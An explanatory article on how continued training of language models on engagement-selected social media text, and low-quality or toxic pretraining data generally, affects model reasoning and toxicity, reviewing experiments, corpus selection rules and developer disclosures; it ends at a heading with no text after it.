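# Continued training of language models on engagement-selected text: effects on reasoning and values

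## What is continued training on engagement-selected text?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. It learns to do this by training on very large amounts of writing. Developers can also train an existing model further on new text, which is called continued training. One source of new text is social media platforms, which also record how people react to each post. These reactions, such as likes, reposts, replies, quotes, votes, clicks and viewing time, are called engagement. Engagement-selected text is text that a developer keeps because its engagement passed a threshold or ranked high.

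Researchers have only recently begun to study whether further training on such text makes a language model reason worse or help more readily with something harmful. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports the only controlled experiment directly on this question. Its title refers to the Oxford word of the year for 2024, which names the damage that trivial online content supposedly does to people. Xing, Hong and colleagues trained four chat models further on short, popular posts from Twitter/X and compared them with copies trained on long posts that had drawn no reaction.

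### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of the text. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the quantity to minimise as

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(next token | earlier tokens)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, and the sum runs over every position in every document. Each training step changes θ slightly, so that the tokens which actually came next get a higher probability. Nothing in the formula separates good writing from bad. If the documents contain insults, then lowering L means giving insults a higher probability in the kind of context where they occurred.

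Few developers publish what goes into each stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question answering, then training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

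Instruction tuning addresses that by training the model on example requests paired with good answers. Developers usually follow it with training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass some check. These later stages are small compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts them at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, under 1% of its pretraining.

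Continued training applies the pretraining formula to new text, starting from the θ that earlier training produced. Researchers call it continual pretraining. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes its purpose as adapting a model to new domains, languages or time periods without starting from scratch. Another survey, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), includes the example of a Japanese model whose developers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on a mixture of Japanese and English.

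The other common reason to continue training a model is to give it newer facts. A model's knowledge stops at the cutoff date of its training data, and repeating the whole of pretraining to move that date costs too much. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, instead continued training six open models on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. Five of the six got better at answering daily news questions about events after their cutoff, and average accuracy over thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of where it had started. So continued training does not in itself damage a model, and any harm from engagement-selected text has to come from the text or from how the training was run.

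Continued training is known to cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. The formula for L contains only the new text, so nothing in it protects those abilities. Öncel and colleagues got good results but still saw some forgetting. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%, a net gain of about 12 points. The standard precaution is to mix some of the old pretraining data back in. Öncel and colleagues got this effect without planning it, because well over half of the web addresses in their new crawls had already appeared in earlier ones. Training only on tweets presumably offers much less of that protection.

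### Source, selection and stage

The source of a text, the rule used to select it, and the stage of training at which developers use it can vary independently, but people who talk about "training on social media" often conflate them.

GPT-2's training data was selected by engagement, but most people would not call it social media text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the data as web pages that Reddit users had shared through links that received at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of net votes. The pages themselves could come from anywhere on the web.

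A corpus can include some social media text that was selected by engagement and some that was not. *Dolma* (2024), an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, includes 80 billion tokens of Reddit posts and comments. It excludes comments with fewer than 3 votes, but for submissions, the posts that open a thread, it lists length limits and no minimum vote count. It also includes about 40 million academic papers, which were not selected by votes.

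Later training varies in a similar way. *TimeLMs* (2022) describes a model that its developers trained further every three months on recent tweets, whether or not anyone had liked them. The model was of an older type that learns by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next one. The midtraining data for OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, included questions and answers from the site Stack Exchange. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the question needed an accepted answer and at least 3 votes, and the answer needed at least 5 votes. This example is less clear-cut than the others because some would count Stack Exchange as social media, and because midtraining is a late phase of building a model, not an update to a finished one.

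| Text | Original mixture | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, picked by engagement | Reddit comments in *Dolma* | Popular tweets in the experiment of Xing and colleagues |
| Social media, not picked by engagement | Reddit submissions in *Dolma* | Recent tweets in *TimeLMs* |
| Other text, picked by engagement | Web pages for GPT-2, described by OpenAI | Stack Exchange answers, described in *OLMo-Detect* |
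| Other text, not picked by engagement | Academic papers in *Dolma* | Educational web pages used by Öncel and colleagues |

Evidence about one combination of source and training stage does not automatically apply to another. GPT-2 was a strong model for its time, but that is weak evidence about the effects of viral tweets, which come from a different source and are used at a different stage of training. The selection rule was also looser for GPT-2's data, which needed only three votes, enough to keep out mostly what nobody wanted, while the popular tweets needed more than 500 reactions.

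### What a selection rule does to text

Let p(x) be the probability of drawing post x from everything on the platform, and s(x) the chance that the selection rule keeps it. The training text then follows

q(x) = p(x)·s(x) / Z

where Z, the sum of p(x)·s(x) over all posts, is simply the share of posts that the rule keeps. The same thing works for any trait T that a post can have, such as anger, brevity or a political slant:

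share of T after selection / share of T before = P(kept | T) / P(kept)

If angry posts pass the threshold twice as often as posts in general, their share doubles in the selected text, even if the developer did not intend it. Traits that put readers off become less common for the same reason, and traits unrelated to engagement keep their share.

Xing and colleagues measured how common the relevant kinds of post were in their Twitter/X data. They define a post's popularity as the sum of its likes, retweets, replies and quotes.

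| Kind of post | Share of posts | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity above 500 | 2.84% | 2.86% |
| Popularity of zero | 42.68% | 38.99% |
| 30 tokens or fewer | 51.09% | 27.48% |
| More than 100 tokens | 1.30% | 3.99% |

If a developer trains only on posts with popularity above 500, P(kept) is 0.0284, and such posts go from 2.84% of the text to all of it, an enrichment of 1/0.0284, or about 35-fold. No other trait can gain more from this filter, because P(kept | T) cannot exceed 1. The limit is lower for common traits. For example, short posts already make up half the platform, so no filter can more than double their share of posts.

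A model trains on tokens, however, so the second column is the better guide to its training data. The two columns agree for popularity but differ for length. Posts of more than 100 tokens make up 1.30% of posts but 3.99% of tokens, so training on them alone increases their share 77-fold when counted by posts and 25-fold when counted by tokens.

The experiment's engagement-selected corpus, the popular-short set, consists of posts under 30 tokens with popularity above 500. The matching control corpus, the long-unpopular set, consists of posts over 100 tokens with popularity of zero. Like the popular-short set, the control is not representative of ordinary Twitter, because long posts are rare. The experiment compares two extremes of the platform, and most posts fall between them.

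The two sets also differed in mood, which the selection rules did not mention. Xing and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over 5,000 posts from each set. The average score for negative sentiment was 0.058 in the long-unpopular set and 0.175 in the popular-short set, three times as high. The effect size (Hedges' g) was 0.55. Length also differs between the sets, so popularity may not account for the whole gap.

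An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the groups average 66 and 60 and the standard deviation is 12, the effect size is 6/12, or 0.5. Hedges' g adds a correction for small samples, which matters when each group has only four models, as in the experiment's main results.

A large ratio can go with a small effect size. Anger scores averaged 0.003 in the long-unpopular set and 0.016 in the popular-short set, a fivefold difference, but g was only 0.24 because both averages are tiny compared with the variation between posts. In the comparisons between models, g is measured against the variation between models. The four models range from half a billion to eight billion parameters and start from very different scores, so g can be modest even if every model's score drops.

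The stage at which developers use selected text comes into the arithmetic as a weight. If selected text is a fraction w of what the model trains on at that stage, the share of trait T in the mix is

(1 − w)·r(T) + w·q(T)

where r(T) is the trait's share in the rest of the text. In *Dolma*, all the Reddit text together comes to a w of under 3%. In the 50-billion-token midtraining mix for OLMo 2, the Stack Exchange data come to 2.45%. (The larger mixes reuse them: *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper that introduced those models, reports repeating them twice in the 100-billion-token version and four times in the 300-billion-token one.) In the experiment on tweets, w goes up to 100%. Take a trait that 10% of ordinary text has and 20% of selected text has. At a weight of 2.45% its share in the mix rises to 10.2%, which hardly anyone would notice. At 100% it doubles.

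Because training happens in order, a small set of tweets can affect a model more than its share of the training data suggests. The popular-short set contains 1.22 million tokens, roughly a five-millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining. But the last steps start from the finished model and fit it only to the new text, while the trillions of earlier tokens no longer contribute updates. Xing and colleagues make the related argument that the breadth of the web dilutes low-quality text in pretraining, and that an update drawn from one source dilutes it less.

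### Filters and rewards

Engagement can also serve as a training reward, which is a different procedure from the filtering described so far. In filtering, a developer selects posts that people wrote, based on how other people reacted to them, and the model learns to predict those posts. The model gets no reward for being popular, and nobody reacts to its own writing.

With a reward, the model writes the candidates itself. In one common version it produces several answers to a request, a scoring function R picks the best, and the developer trains the model on the winner. Krishnamurthy gives the distribution that this approaches as the number of candidates grows:

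new probability of y ∝ p(y)·exp(R(y)/τ)

Here p(y) is the probability that the model would have written y anyway, and a smaller τ gives the reward R more weight. The formula has the same form as before, with exp(R/τ) in place of s(x), but p now describes the model's own output. So when likes or clicks supply R, the procedure can favour text that no person ever posted. It can also be repeated on the changed model, which is already more likely to produce the kind of text that was rewarded in the previous round.

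## How do developers use social media text and votes in training?

Social media text makes up anywhere from under 3% to 50% of documented pretraining mixtures. Bashlovkina, Matthews and colleagues (2023) report in *SMILE* that it made up 50% of the pretraining data for LaMDA and PaLM, two Google models from 2022. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and was among the strongest models of its day, so a model can perform well even with a lot of social media text in its original mixture. We can't tell from this figure how good PaLM would have been without that text, or how Google chose it.

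Other figures depend on what counts as social media. Xing and colleagues calculate that about 17.24% of The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, is social or user-generated text. They do not list the components they counted, but *REGMIX* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the size of every component, and five of them add up to exactly that share.

| Component of The Pile | Size (GiB) | Share |
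|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 125.54 | 10.01% |
| Stack Exchange | 64.39 | 5.13% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 11.03 | 0.88% |
| Hacker News | 7.80 | 0.62% |
| YouTube subtitles | 7.47 | 0.60% |

If these are the right five, most of the 17.24% is OpenWebText2, which follows GPT-2's method and consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to, not social media text. Without OpenWebText2, the share falls to 7.2%, most of which is Stack Exchange. None of The Pile's 22 components is a collection of tweets.

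The Reddit text in *Dolma* is a narrow selection of social media text. The paper gives its size as 80 billion tokens in one place and 89 billion in another, or 2.6% to 2.9% of the corpus. Besides requiring 3 votes for a comment, the developers dropped comments under 500 characters and submissions under 400. They also excluded 26,123 forums that Reddit had banned or that had too much adult content, and removed posts that a classifier flagged as toxic. Five hundred characters is a little over 100 tokens, so even the shortest comments in *Dolma* are about as long as the shortest posts in the long-unpopular set of the tweet experiment. The average Reddit document in *Dolma* has about 236 tokens.

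*Dolma* also reports an experiment on how to format Reddit text. The developers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on three versions of the data: every post as a separate document, comments joined into dialogues, and whole threads joined together. Separate documents gave the best results, and the developers suspect that the artificial formatting of joined threads did harm. They did not compare a corpus with Reddit to one without it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Reddit text helped.

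Ordinary web filters tend to remove social media text. C4, a widely used corpus of filtered web pages, leaves out very short paragraphs, offensive language and sentences without closing punctuation. As a result, according to Bashlovkina and colleagues, it contains no Twitter data. A developer who wants a model to understand tweets therefore has to add them.

There are reasons to want that. Bashlovkina and colleagues compared the token frequencies of social media posts (80% Twitter, 20% Reddit) with those of ordinary web text from the same months, using the symmetric KL divergence

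Σ (p_i − q_i)·ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the frequencies of token i in the two collections. The sum is zero for identical collections, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a significant difference. Here it was above 2.8 in every month. The vocabulary of the posts also changed about twice as fast from month to month as that of the web text. A small model that the researchers trained on both kinds of text beat the best model of similar size by 4.2 points on a set of social media tasks, such as recognising irony or toxic comments. The fast turnover is also a reason to return to social media for continued training, since a model's knowledge of how people write there goes out of date sooner.

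### What companies disclose

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has the easiest access to tweets because it belongs to the same group as X. In July 2024 X's support page still said that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data", but the technology site Thurrott reported that X was by then using public posts for training and fine-tuning. The Swiss data protection authority, the FDPIC, looked into the practice and found that X used people's posts by default but had let them opt out since 16 July 2024.

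xAI has since used posts in pretraining. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated July, lists "social media posts" among the pretraining data. The August revision, published under the company's new name as SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), specifies that the posts are from X. It puts the total training text at more than 10 trillion tokens but doesn't give X's share. It says that the company "curated and filtered" the data "for quality and safety" and excludes users who opted out.

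Both versions also say that the model is "continuously refined on new data" collected after June 2026. The summaries don't specify the data or the method. The refinement could include continued training on recent posts, which would be close to what the tweet experiment tested, but it could equally be instruction tuning or reinforcement learning on other data.

Developers outside X have less access to its data. Vidonne (2025) reported in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune* that X's developer terms now forbid using its content or API to train or fine-tune a foundation model. Xing and colleagues used a public dataset collected in 2023. If anyone runs a large update on current tweets with X's permission, it will most likely be xAI or a company that has a deal with X.

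Meta says that its training data includes publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook, and that it uses them because public content helps models to be "contextually aware" and to behave as people expect. Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (April 2025) reported that Meta would also use the public posts and comments of its European users, but not private WhatsApp conversations. Reddit sells access to its posts and announced agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024.

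In these statements, no company says that it selects posts by engagement. X comes closest, on a help page where it says it may share a user's "top posts" and "engagement" with xAI, but its stated purpose is to personalise Grok for that user. xAI may well have the data to filter posts by popularity, but it has published no statement that it does.

This lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that companies don't select posts by engagement. The two Grok summaries follow an official EU form, which covers data sources, sizes, opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but not how a company chose among the posts it had. "Filtered for quality" could mean many things, including a minimum number of likes. The experiment on popular tweets is best read as a test of something a platform's owner could easily do, possibly without thinking of it as a risk.

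### Votes as a mark of quality

Several developers of open corpora say they select text by votes. The practice goes back at least to WebText, the 2019 corpus used to train GPT-2, which included only pages linked from Reddit with at least 3 karma. OpenAI treated the votes as a rough sign that people had found a page interesting, educational or funny. Most people who upvoted a link were presumably not considering whether the page was well written, and some probably had not opened it.

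The DataComp-LM (DCLM) filter uses votes less directly. DCLM is a benchmark that compares training sets while keeping the model and training recipe fixed. To build the filter, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random web pages, then trained a small fastText classifier to tell the two apart. They used it to score every page in a web crawl and kept the top 10%.

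The filter's good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and from high-scoring answers on ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In the filtered corpus, the language model trains on web pages that resemble these answers, not on the answers themselves.

Li and colleagues compared filters by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the output of each. The score below is average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100.

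| How the web pages were filtered | Score |
|---|---|
| fastText with ExplainLikeImFive and OpenHermes as good examples | 30.2 |
| A small model's confidence in the words of the page | 29.2 |
| Low perplexity (a small model finds the page predictable) | 29.0 |
| A language model's opinion on whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Basic clean-up only | 27.5 |
| A classifier on text embeddings (numerical summaries of a page) | 27.2 |
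| Removal of pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Top 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |

The winning margin is one point, and Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between runs. I would put more weight on the bottom row, where filtering by PageRank did worse than basic clean-up alone. PageRank scores a page by the links that lead to it, so it is the closest thing in the table to a measure of popularity.

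In a second comparison, Li and colleagues used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and changed only the filter's good examples. The combination of ExplainLikeImFive and OpenHermes scored 41.0, a mixture resembling the one behind GPT-3's filter scored 37.5, Wikipedia 35.7 and OpenWebText2 34.7. Reddit votes helped to choose the good examples for both the best filter and the worst, so voting alone does not explain why the best one worked. The votes were on answers to questions in ExplainLikeImFive and on links to pages of any kind in OpenWebText2.

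The form of the text is a more likely explanation. The classifier's only input is words, so it can detect the kind of writing that received votes but not the votes themselves. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a page's score the most, and they include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "ELI5", the forum's abbreviation. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) likewise describes the good examples as mostly instructions, questions and answers on a broad range of topics. Measuring what the votes added would require training a second classifier on low-scoring answers from the same forum. The comparisons above don't include such a classifier, and they don't separate the Reddit answers from the OpenHermes ones.

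Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data. So even a vote based purely on quality may be a poor guide to which text is useful for training. The next section discusses whether filters like this one still help at much larger scale.

The main uses of votes and reactions differ in what people reacted to and in what the model then trains on:

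| Corpus | What people reacted to | Rule | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText (2019) | A link on Reddit | At least 3 karma | The linked page |
| *Dolma* (2024) | A Reddit comment | At least 3 votes and 500 characters | The comment |
| DCLM (2024) | An answer in ExplainLikeImFive | High score | Web pages that resemble such answers |
| Popular-short set (2025) | A tweet | Popularity above 500, under 30 tokens | The tweet |

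### Why votes and likes can select opposite kinds of text

A selection rule can only choose from what people have posted, so its results depend on the source. In ExplainLikeImFive, people ask questions, and the forum's rules require direct replies to be explanations. The highest-scoring reply is probably a good explanation, and even the lowest-scoring one is usually an attempt to explain. Twitter/X posts can be about anything, and half are 30 tokens or shorter. A like there may be a response to a joke, a piece of news or a celebrity's holiday.

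The two rules also differ in what a post is compared with. A top answer ranked above other answers to the same question, which roughly the same readers could see. A threshold of 500 reactions is the same for every tweet on the platform, so whether a tweet passes depends heavily on how many people see it. If one in a thousand people reacts to a dull post seen by a million, it gets 1,000 reactions and passes, while an excellent post seen by a thousand people gets only 100 and fails, even if one in ten reacts. Xing and colleagues similarly note that a poorly written post can become popular because an influential account posted it.

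Disapproval lowers a post's Reddit score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, but it can raise a post's popularity in the tweet experiment, where every reply or quote adds to the total, however hostile it is. If 300 people approve of a post and 400 object to it, its Reddit score is −100 and it fails the Reddit rule. On Twitter/X the objectors have no downvote that counts, so some of them reply or quote the post to complain. If all 400 do, its popularity is 700 and it passes the threshold.

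*Dolma* requires votes partly on the grounds that low-scoring comments are more likely to lead to emotionally charged exchanges. The more negative mood of the popular-short set fits this argument but doesn't prove it.

The people who react also differ. Readers of ExplainLikeImFive have mostly chosen a forum about explanations, and some of them want to know the answer. A popular tweet reaches followers and also strangers to whom the platform's ranking has shown it. The ranking favours posts that are predicted to draw reactions, so a high count partly reflects how widely the ranking had already spread the tweet. Reddit has a similar problem. It usually shows high-scoring comments first, so an early lead brings more readers and votes, and a good answer that arrives late may never catch up. But this favours one answer over another to the same question, so the selected text is still an explanation.

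Of these differences, likes explain length the least. In the data of Xing and colleagues, popular tweets made up almost the same share of tokens as of posts, so they were about as long as other tweets. The popular-short set is short because the researchers added a limit of 30 tokens, just as the comments in *Dolma* are long because its developers added a minimum of 500 characters. A developer who filtered tweets by likes alone would get text of ordinary length for the platform, which is still far shorter than a typical Reddit explanation.

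## Does low-quality or toxic text in the original mixture damage a model?

A large model trained for long enough can tolerate a lot of low-quality text in its original mixture, and may even benefit from it. Toxic text makes a model more toxic right after pretraining, but a moderate amount can also make the toxicity easier to remove later. Filtering still helps at today's scale, however, and all of these results come from models that also trained on plenty of good text.

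### Filtered and unfiltered web text

Filters such as DCLM's discard most of a web crawl. If the crawl is big enough, the developer can replace the discarded pages with more good ones. If it isn't, the developer has to train the model on the same good pages repeatedly, and at some point the model may learn more from a new mediocre page than from a good page it has already been trained on fifty times.

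In May 2026, researchers tested whether low-quality text damages a model, using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They drew pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, repeating the text as often as a run required. On the smallest pool, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. Filtering helped small models and short runs, but large models that trained for long enough did best on the raw pool. The researchers mainly measured how well a model predicted held-out text. Results on three easy question-answering benchmarks were much noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

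The strict filters may have done worse than the raw pool only because they left too little text. The full DCLM recipe kept about 2% of the smallest pool, or some 13 million tokens. The researchers therefore gave that recipe 100 million tokens, more than a milder filter called RefinedWeb had left, and the raw pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since 100 million tokens is still far less than the raw pool's 670 million.

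How long a model must train before raw text beats RefinedWeb depends on the size of the pool. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the pool of 670 million tokens, about three passes at 2 billion tokens and about ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a model with 80 million parameters, raw text beat RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but never on the largest.

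The researchers then extrapolated to the whole of Common Crawl, about 240 trillion tokens. They estimated compute as

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. The largest training runs so far have used around 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less, and one forecast expects 10²⁹ by 2030. At 600 training tokens per parameter, one of the assumptions behind the estimate, 10³⁰ FLOPs means a model of about 17 trillion parameters that reads all of Common Crawl some 40 times.

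That is a long way to extrapolate from pools of 10 billion tokens, and the researchers note that the two curves may never cross in very long runs. They also expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited, which is currently everywhere. They trained their models on text in no particular order, without instruction tuning or other later training.

### Why a large model can tolerate bad text

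The same researchers added random text to the smallest pool in one test and documents with their words shuffled in another. Neither did much harm to large models. A model with 330 million parameters predicted ordinary web pages better, on average, after training on the pool plus twice as much shuffled text than after training on the pool alone. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) likewise found that random noise raised a model's prediction loss by much less than its share of the text, but they warn that it may still hurt performance on practical tasks.

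The shuffled text did do harm at the first token of a document, where the model's advantage disappeared. This suggests that the model relies on context to separate the two kinds of text. After a few scrambled words, it can predict that more will follow, and after a few normal ones, it can ignore what it learned from the scrambled documents. At the first token it has no preceding words to use, so it mixes the two up.

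Keeping them apart takes capacity. The researchers illustrate this with a very simple linear model that has to learn ρ separate tasks, some from good data and some from bad, whose inputs never overlap. If the model has room for r tasks, its smallest possible error is

noise + σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ

where each σ² is the error from leaving out one task, with the largest first. If r is at least ρ, the model learns everything and the bad data costs nothing. If r is smaller, the tasks compete, and a useful one may lose out to a useless one that is more common. Real models are far more complicated, but the pattern matches the experiments, in which small models suffered from raw text and large ones did not.

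Text that gives wrong answers is different, because nothing in the context marks it as bad. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it. Suppose that a share P of the relevant training examples gives the right answer, and that a filter keeps a fraction a of the right examples and b of the wrong ones. If the model simply predicts each answer in proportion to how often it occurs, filtering reduces its loss by

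−log(P + (1 − P)·b/a)

This is positive only if the filter keeps right answers more often than wrong ones (b < a). A perfect filter gains 0.69 when P is 0.5 but only 0.05 when P is 0.95. At the higher value, a strict filter that throws out most of the right answers can easily do harm.

The researchers argue that P is high on the web. They searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to test questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the figures were 5.89 and zero. These subjects have rare keywords and fairly settled answers, so the ratio may be worse for topics on which many people are wrong.

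### Adding 4chan to the mixture

Toxic text is a separate issue from low-quality text, since an insult can be grammatical. Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) trained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that any harm would come from the added text and not from a loss of clean text. They trained each version twice.

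General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the scores were as follows:

| Share of 4chan | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 5% | 31.5% |
| 10% | 32.1% |
| 15% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 32.8% |
| 25% | 31.4% |

For this comparison, Li and colleagues used checkpoints trained on the same total number of tokens. Guessing would score 25%, so these are weak models. With two runs per mixture, a gain of 1.6 points doesn't mean much. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%, but the models got steadily better at recognising toxic text.

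They also wrote more of it. With 10% 4chan, average toxicity on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups, rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. On a second set of prompts it rose from 31.2 to 46.1. The order reversed once the researchers tried to make the models less toxic:

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
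|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on comparisons of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity while it generates text. The loss columns measure how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, which is a rough measure of collateral damage. Strong steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan data, so comparing the two models at the same setting is slightly unfair. But with weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets of prompts than the clean model with medium steering, and it had a lower loss.

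With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. Training on examples or comparisons worked about equally well at 10% and 15%. The best proportion of 4chan text probably depends on model and corpus size, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

Their explanation starts from the idea that a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction v in the model's internal activity, so that more toxic text pushes the activity further along v. A model has many more concepts than dimensions, and the directions therefore have to overlap. The entanglement of concept i is its largest overlap with any other concept j:

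E_i = max |v_i · v_j|

All the directions have length 1, so E is 0 if v_i is at right angles to every other direction and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Steering the activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it by up to 10·E units along the direction of some other concept. That shift can reach 8 units if E is 0.8, which may make the model write badly, but only 4 if E is 0.4. A model with a clearer representation of toxicity can therefore be steered more strongly before its writing gets worse.

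In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, a rare feature was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it. The evidence for Olmo-1B was indirect. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads, small components of the model. When the model had been trained with 25% 4chan data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average. There were also more highly accurate heads, which mattered more because steering acts only on the 30 best.

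Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using 1.7-billion-parameter models and 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text. They trained the others also on refusal examples and on harmful pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger, starting at the beginning of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it. Immediately after pretraining, the safe-only model was the least safe. Models exposed to the rewritten pages earlier also separated safe from harmful text more clearly in their internal representations. But the safe-only model had no refusal examples either, so this is weaker evidence for including raw toxic text than it first appears.

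### The case for filtering

The strongest evidence that junk text damages a model comes from an artificial setting. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of factual information each model stored per parameter. They then made seven-eighths of the training text junk by adding biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared no more than once. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20.

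Longer training reduced the loss of capacity. Compared with 100 exposures without junk, capacity was 3 times lower after 300 exposures with junk, 1.5 times lower after 600, and 1.3 times lower after 1,000. So the junk mostly slowed learning, which fits the finding that raw web text catches up in long runs. But the slowdown was large, as 1,000 exposures with junk took 80 times as much training as 100 without.

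Junk biographies did no harm when they described only 1,000 people, repeated in many variations, presumably because the model soon learned them and had nothing more to store. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, the loss of capacity at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Without that token, useful and useless biographies looked alike, which makes this close to a worst case. Tweets and textbooks look different, so they should be easier for a model to distinguish in pretraining.

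Tests on real web text show smaller effects. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. Some read versions of C4 from which the researchers had removed pages according to automatic scores for quality (similarity to sources such as books and Wikipedia) or toxicity:

| Pages removed from C4 | Text left | Change in question-answering score |
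|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, mildest filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic, mildest filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, strictest filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Removing low-quality pages helped even though it left less training data, and the mildest filter helped most. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* also reports that very aggressive filtering can make a model worse, probably because a quality score only approximates what a developer wants.

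Removing toxic pages made the models less toxic but worse at answering questions and at recognising toxic text. Part of the drop in question answering may come from having less text. The 4chan experiment, which held the clean text constant, found almost no effect on general ability in either direction. Quality filters made the models more toxic. Text can evidently be both high-quality and toxic. In The Pile, for example, books had high quality scores and more profanity than the other sources.

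Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from The Pile. The average question-answering score rose by 0.4% without social media text, which they report as 1.2% of the corpus, and fell by 4.8% without Common Crawl. They trained only one model per version, so the 0.4% rise is best read as no detectable effect. A large effect would be unlikely anyway from removing so little text.

Better scores also don't prove that a filter has found better text in general. According to Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an ideal classifier of the kind used in DCLM ranks a page x by the ratio

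p_good(x) / p_web(x)

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page among the classifier's good examples (the good set) and on the web. A page can score highly because it resembles the good set, or because it is unlike the rest of the web. In their experiments, stricter filtering usually raised benchmark scores but often made the model worse at predicting the good set itself.

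Nait Saada and colleagues also built a good set large enough to train on directly, and used it to filter the web again. The model trained on the filtered pages reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the good set. They conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad text, and that the text the filters favour happens to resemble common benchmarks.

This is consistent with the finding that large models do best without a filter. Nait Saada and colleagues always had enough filtered text to avoid repeating any of it, while the experiments of May 2026 repeated limited pools of text many times. Filtering helps as long as a developer has good text to replace what is removed.

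### Why these results do not carry over to continued training

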